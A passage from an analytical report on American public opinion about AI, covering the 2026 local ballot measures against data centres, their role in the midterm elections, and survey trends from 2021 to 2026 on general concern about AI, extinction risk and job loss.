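| Non-binding statement of support, rejected | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning or other permission, rejected | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Extra review of large developments, rejected | 1 | North Dakota |

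The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, but several reports overstated its losses elsewhere. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong, since only five measures, in three states, were full bans. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a more sceptical account, says that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, but six were pro-industry proposals that voters rejected, which leaves 15 restrictions.

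Many of the restrictions were narrow, but the margins were wide. A common restriction applies only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that a ban on large facilities won 79% of the vote in Sunbury, Ohio, and a limit on projects above 25 megawatts won 80% in Trenton.

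The result in 40 of the 41 contests is still a poor estimate of national opinion, because measures usually reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project and its opponents have organised. Some places also voted more than once (Wilmington, Ohio, held four of the contests). In the exit poll, which is better evidence, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, and majorities did so in all the Senate battlegrounds, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

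### From one town to ten states

By the end of 2025, residents of Frederick County, Maryland, were campaigning for a referendum against a plan to open land to data centres. They submitted 24,053 signatures in March 2026, and election officials accepted 21,029. The petition drew about a third as many signatures as the Statement on Superintelligence had drawn worldwide by July, on the lower of its two counts.

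On 7 April 2026 the Milwaukee suburb of Port Washington voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls the vote the first of its kind in the country. That week, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the whole year. In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, according to the unofficial count in Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. By the evening of 3 November, voters had decided 47 measures, and three more were due in December.

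Opinion moved in the same direction. Opposition in Annenberg's panel had risen to 61% by the summer. In August, local opposition was 65% in one survey and 75% in another, by the news site Heatmap. Because these later figures come from other pollsters, they don't necessarily mean that opposition kept rising.

The campaigns seem to fit Van Zomeren and colleagues' description of mobilisation much better than anything AGI forecasts have produced. Barry Blankenship started a group in Trenton after companies proposed two data centres near his home. He had a specific grievance, neighbours who shared it and a vote they could win. A statewide coalition, Conserve Ohio, helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures.

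### Is it about AI?

The strongest evidence that the opposition is mainly local comes from the opponents themselves. In August, survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults about a data centre in their community, and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the results:

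- Harm to the environment, including water supplies, came up in 28% of answers.
- Noise, ugliness and other damage to the quality of life came up in 15%.
- Distrust of AI or of the industry came up in 13%.
- Higher bills for power and water came up in 10%.

In Ohio, WVXU's reporter emphasised residents' bills more. Residents told her they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to give up next. They also complained of secrecy about data centre projects. The text of the measures matches these complaints. The measures set limits in megawatts, acres and gallons, and would restrict any large enough data centre, whether or not it was used for AI.

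On the other side, CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. If people objected only to noise, their opinions about AI should make little difference. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see or vote against. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". This reading suits his campaign on AI, but others without that role partly agreed. At the Newsweek webinar, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing worries about water and bills as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning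 faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. People who distrust technology companies may dislike both AI and data centres without one dislike causing the other. Stated reasons can also mislead, because residents who want to stop a project soon learn that a planning board will consider complaints about noise but not about the future of humanity. Buchanan's focus groups show how hard it is to separate the motives. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Hearing that data centres also run Netflix and satellite navigation did little to persuade participants, which suggests that AI wasn't the whole problem. But some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data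 centres were needed.

An experiment could measure how much AI contributes to opposition to data centers. Researchers could describe the same data center, with the same demand for power and water, to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that it will train AI and the other that it will store bank records. They could then compare opposition in the two groups.

I think the votes are good evidence that people are mobilising against the AI industry, but weak evidence that they are mobilising about advanced AI. If a company builds the same data centre in the next state instead, residents who feared for their wells get what they wanted, but those who fear superintelligence gain little.

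### What candidates said, and whether it worked

Democrats attacked Republicans over data centres in several of the largest races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that the state would stop issuing permits. Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whose vote for tax breaks for data centre developers was a major campaign issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

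President Trump defended the industry. He said that Americans who want to live in "crime-infested areas" and "squalor" should not have a data centre.

Climate groups credit the issue with some of these victories. Pete Maysmith, president of the League of Conservation Voters, said it "helped propel" Brown to victory. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, gaining a net 262 seats in state legislatures by Ballotpedia's early count. Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Shapiro won and Abbott lost, which their parties explain better than their positions on data centres. Inflation was a more obvious influence. In Texas, about a fifth of voters said it had caused their family severe hardship, and about three-quarters of those voters backed the Democratic candidate for the Senate.

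The August survey offers a more careful version of the climate groups' claim. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the opposition may not have come before the voting choice, since a voter who had already decided to vote for Hinojosa might have adopted her view of data centres.

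There was also limited room to change voters' minds. J.L. Partners estimated a 15-point swing to the Democrats since 2024, with 10 points coming from differences in who turned out and 5 from people switching sides. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican. Nobody has shown that the issue decided a close race or brought some people to the polls, though it could have done either.

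### The industry's money

Technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. That is roughly 750 times what PauseAI UK spends in a year. The network's affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, thinks some industry leaders want loose rules and will fund both sides to get them.

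AI firms also put millions of dollars into races across Ohio, on both sides, according to The New Republic. The money clearly didn't make data centres popular there, and Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters "rejected industry-backed candidates". But its candidates' wins and losses would be a poor measure of the industry's influence, because a donor who funds both parties will have allies in office whoever wins, and may get what it wants when a bill reaches committee.

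### Promises and local laws

The local measures had the election's most immediate effect on the law, and they mostly apply to future projects. State laws often protect approvals a developer already has, and WVXU expected Ohio projects with permits to go ahead. The National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres could profit, because limits on new ones reduce competition and may raise rents.

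Most of the winners would not take office until January 2027, so Hinojosa's moratorium was still a promise in December. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the local results justified a national ban on data centres. The Cato Institute objected that such decisions belong to local communities, including those that want a data centre, and Mamo also opposed a national ban because some places need the investment. Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. In Ohio, Conserve Ohio was collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the effort, and its research foundation counts $40 billion of past and planned investment through 2030.

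## 2021 to 2026: what the repeated surveys show

The November votes show what Americans did about AI in one autumn, but we need repeated surveys to tell whether they had been growing more worried. Pew has asked about concern and excitement over AI since 2021, YouGov has asked about AI and human extinction since 2023, and Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete. General concern rose steeply between December 2022 and August 2023 and has changed little since. Worry about jobs rose later, and the groups that worry most have changed.

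### One jump in six readings

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the whole series:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
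| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The title is accurate for the five years as a whole, but nearly all the growth came between 2022 and 2023. That 14-point rise was more than five times the 2.5 points needed to rule out chance, while the 2-point rise between 2025 and 2026 fell short of that threshold.

A change below the threshold could still be real, but it can't be large. Pew's figures for 2023 and 2026 are both 52%, so the change over those three years is zero, give or take 2.5 points. Rounding could add nearly another point. Even at the top of that range, concern would have grown by only about one point a year, compared with 14 points in less than eight months before that.

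The two surveys on either side of the jump are also the most directly comparable in the table, because Pew Research Center used the same wording and interview method in both. On net, about two-thirds of the rise came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, and most of the rest came from people who had been more excited than concerned.

Pew's December 2022 survey began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too early for most people to have used it much. By the following August, Americans had also had time to hear about GPT-4, the two open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Because there is only one reading before these events and one after, nobody can say how much of the jump in concern came from the chatbots rather than the warnings.

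Our bookkeeper could also answer Pew's question about AI in daily life with her bank's chatbot in mind and never think of AGI.

### The young grew more worried, and the parties swapped places

The national figure has stayed level since 2023 because large changes have cancelled each other out. The figures below come from two Pew Research Center reports, *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) for age and *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) for party. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

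| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | −2 |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 56% | +10 |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 49% | −10 |

If about a fifth of Pew's respondents were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be about 4 points, and a change between two surveys would have to exceed 5.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The rise among the youngest adults and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 are both about twice that. The party groups are larger, so a 10-point change in them is even less likely to arise by chance.

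Some of the rise among the young could come from new people entering the group. Over five years, five of the twelve birth years in the 18-to-29 group move out and five new ones move in. Suppose that everyone who stayed in the group had kept to the 31% of 2021. To bring the group to 55%, the share of concerned newcomers would have to be:

(55 − 31 × 7/12) ÷ (5/12) ≈ 89%

Many young adults probably changed their minds about AI. The share who were more excited than concerned also fell, from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

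Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a different question. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, but among those under 30 it rose from 30% to 47%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen from about 42% to about 37%. I find the two series much more persuasive together than alone, because an odd sample or wording would be unlikely to produce the same result twice.

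The party changes came mostly from people with the strongest political views. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew Research Center found no significant change since 2023 among moderates in either party.

Concern among Democrats was 46% in both 2023 and August 2024, then rose to 51% in June 2025 and 56% a year later. President Trump returned to office between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and promoted the AI industry, which may have made his opponents warier of it and his supporters more relaxed. But Republican concern had already dropped from 59% to 55% by August 2024, so his presidency can't be the whole explanation. The Democratic figure could also rise without anyone changing their opinion of AI, if voters angry about the president's support for AI companies started calling themselves Democrats.

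The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points in a YouGov poll from late September 2026, compared with 7 in Pew's June survey. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The president dismissed calls for AI guardrails between the two surveys, but the surveys also used different measures. YouGov counted people who called the risks "very serious", while Pew counted those who were "more concerned than excited", so the two gaps can't show that the parties moved further apart that summer.

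### Worry about extinction fell and then came back

YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, a question much closer to the campaigners' subject. It asked this twice in April 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two figures for 2025.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
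|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents and the others about 1,000 each, with margins of error of 3 or 4 points. The 10-point fall from the first poll to late 2024 is far too large to be chance. The rise from March to June 2025 is less certain. When two polls each have a 4-point margin, they must differ by more than 5.7 points for the change to be statistically significant, and these differ by 6 after rounding. By June 2025, concern was back at its 2023 level or slightly below it. The share who were *very* concerned was 16%, compared with 19% in the first poll.

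YouGov ran the second April poll because critics thought the first had primed people to be afraid. In the first poll, the extinction question came straight after one that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov moved the pause question later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% chose that answer, and 46% were again concerned. With 1,000 respondents, an effect of about 3 points could have gone undetected, but the first poll's design clearly did not create most of the worry.

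Support for a six-month pause was less stable. In the first poll, 69% were in favour. Later that month, a third of the second poll's sample saw exactly the same question, and 61% of them were in favour. The first poll came soon after the pause letter, and the order of questions also differed. An 8-point fall within one month is a reason to be cautious about any apparent trend based on two polls.

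Rethink Priorities' objection, that the extinction question mixes likelihood with badness and anxiety, is more serious. Other results from the second poll suggest that concern depends on more than likelihood. In that poll, 62% of respondents thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI, 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. Respondents were also slightly less concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about extinction caused by AI, which makes little sense unless naming a cause prompts worry.

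We can still use the question to measure a trend, because any confusion was presumably much the same in each survey. But when the share rises, we don't know whether more people expect a catastrophe or the same expectation has become more upsetting.

Worry about extinction and concern about AI in daily life were also concentrated in different age groups in 2023. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). A few months later, Pew found that adults under 30 were the least concerned about AI in daily life. Pew's series therefore can't be used to track worry about extinction.

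The newest figures are broken down by ideology. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race. By September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, and everyone else answered as they did in April 2023, the 19-point rise among liberals would lift the national share by about 5 points, to around 51%. This is a rough guess because moderates may have moved in either direction, but the national share would be well below its 2023 level only if concern among moderates had fallen sharply.

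Conservatives' views on the risk of extinction from AI held steady, while conservative Republicans became much less concerned about AI in daily life. These results are compatible, because people can come to like current AI tools and remain just as afraid of what later systems may do.

### More people expect AI to take jobs

The clearest recent increase is in the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, which asks about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. It had been 75% before dipping to 73%, so the rise over the longer period was only 4 points. In Quinnipiac's polls, it rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. All three pollsters found an increase, though its size varied considerably,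 and Pew's 7-point rise is well beyond what chance would explain.

The same groups' views on jobs changed most. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, and from 62% to 75% in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share rose from 58% to 75% among Democrats but stayed at about 70% among Republicans, so Republicans had been the more pessimistic party on jobs as well in 2024.

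Far fewer workers fear losing their own jobs than expect other people to lose theirs. In August 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier, according to Saad (2026) in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The figure was 13% when Gallup first asked in 2017, 15% in 2021 and, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, 22% in August 2023.

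The 7-point rise is less secure than it looks, because Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) included only 507 workers. Gallup gives a maximum margin of 6 points, which applies to a share of 50%. For a share *p*, it shrinks to:

margin = maximum margin × 2 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) )

The margin of error is 5.3 points for 27% and, if the 2025 sample was similar, 4.8 points for 20%. The two shares must differ by more than 7.2 points for the change to be statistically significant, so a rise of 7 is borderline. The 12-point rise since 2021 is well above that threshold. I would trust the five-year increase and treat the size of the latest one as provisional.

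Unlike the other series, Gallup's also covers the same workers' worries about layoffs, wage cuts, reduced hours and lost benefits. If workers had become gloomier in general, or if the sample had included more pessimists, those worries should have grown too. In 2023 they had not grown significantly since 2021, and dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that they were largely stable again in 2026. So something about technology in particular was worrying people.

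The increase after 2021 came first from graduates. The share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share of workers without a degree stayed at 24%. Chatbots that write letters and computer code threatened a kind of work that earlier machines had mostly not affected. Between 2025 and 2026 worry rose in both groups, to 25% of graduates and 29% of workers without a degree. The gap by age is now larger than the gap by education. Workers under and over 45 were about equally worried in 2017 and 2018, but by 2026 34% of the younger group were worried, compared with 19% of the older group.

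Workers' fear for their own jobs probably grew after the middle of 2025. In both July 2023 and June 2025, YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31% in the ten months to June 2025. By March 2026, Quinnipiac had found an increase in the share of employed people worried about their own jobs, and Gallup found one in August.

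### Increases that may not be increases

Chapman University's survey of American fears put AI in the top ten for the first time in 2026. That was also the first year Chapman asked specifically about AI, so Americans may have been just as afraid of it in 2025.

The choice of starting year can also make a recovery look like a new rise. Gallup's "more harm than good" share rose 8 points between 2025 and 2026, but it had already been 40% in 2023. YouGov's extinction series had its lowest readings in late 2024 and early 2025. Quinnipiac's question about harm in day-to-day life starts in April 2025, close to those low points, so part of its 11-point rise over the following year could be a return to an earlier level that Quinnipiac never measured.

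When a survey series is short, a "new high" may be due to chance. With six readings and no underlying trend, the latest has a one-in-six chance of being the highest. YouGov found that the shares of respondents who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose 5 points between March and June 2025. These four increases are weaker evidence than increases from separate samples would be, because the same people answered all four questions in each poll. If the June sample happened to include more worriers than the March one, all four figures would have risen together.

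Those increases may also have been temporary, or limited to certain questions. In March 2025, when YouGov asked Americans to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". YouGov's *AI* (2026) has identical figures from a poll taken a year later. Between the two polls, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%. People can expect worse effects without describing their feelings differently, but reporting only one of these questions would give a misleading account of the year.

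YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned about *a technology* ending the human race. That could include nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, so the figure doesn't belong in the AI extinction series, and its being lower than the 43% of June 2025 isn't evidence that worry about AI fell.

### Does it apply outside the United States?

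All these series are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the same week as several warnings about AI risk, so the increase it reports may be a brief reaction to the news. The King's College London and Swedish surveys have each been run only once so far.

There is little reason to assume that other countries followed the American pattern. The swap between Democrats and Republicans seems closely tied to American politics, and a country where neither government nor opposition is closely associated with AI companies might show no such split. The same goes for local fights over data centres. ChatGPT arrived internationally, so a jump in 2023 is more plausible elsewhere.

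### Did nearer dates cause the worry?

The timing best fits a link between AI timelines and public concern in 2023, when Hinton and Yoshua Bengio moved their expected dates earlier in the same months that Pew's figure rose by 14 points. But ChatGPT could have caused both changes. AI Impacts didn't survey researchers until that autumn, after Pew had recorded the jump, so news of the researchers' new date of 2047 can't have caused it. In 2018, Americans already gave dates far earlier than the experts' but didn't rank AI high among their worries.

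After 2023, public concern does not closely follow AI timelines. Researchers' expected date moved earlier again, to 2042, between the autumn of 2023 and December 2024, while Pew's figure stayed level and YouGov's extinction figure fell. The researchers' date was not published until 2026, so the public probably could not have reacted to it, but whatever impressed the researchers evidently did not alarm everyone else. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier in April 2026, and Pew found only a 2-point change in June.

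The rise in extinction worry between March and June 2025 is the campaigners' best evidence, because the *AI 2027* scenario came out in April. But YouGov did not poll between the scenario's release and other news that spring, including Dario Amodei's warning in May about office jobs, so its surveys can't isolate the scenario's effect. The increase is also barely distinguishable from chance.

A change in expected dates also can't easily explain why the parties moved apart. If it were the main cause, concern should have risen in both parties, perhaps by different amounts, but Republican concern fell. It's possible that only Democrats heard the nearer dates, or that only Democrats believed them, and no pollster has published repeated figures on expected dates by party that could rule this out. But that account would need to explain why trust in forecasters should divide along party lines. Trump's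 support for the industry is a simpler explanation for at least part of the split.

Age fits the campaigners' argument better. Gallup found that worry grew among younger workers and stayed level among older ones, which is the pattern to expect if workers had absorbed the experts' dates. A worker who is 30 in 2026 and retires at 65 will stop work in 2061, the year that AI Impacts' first survey gave for HLMI. The newer date of 2042 falls when she is 46, well before she retires. A colleague who is 50 in 2026 will retire in 2041, before HLMI arrives on either forecast.

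But young workers can have reason to worry about AI even if they have never heard of AI timelines. According to the dpa-AFX report, AI's overall effect on American employment was still modest in 2026, with unemployment at 4.1%, but there were signs of weaker hiring for junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A 24-year-old whose hundred applications for entry-level jobs have gone unanswered has a reason to fear AI that her 55-year-old father, in the same trade, doesn't have.
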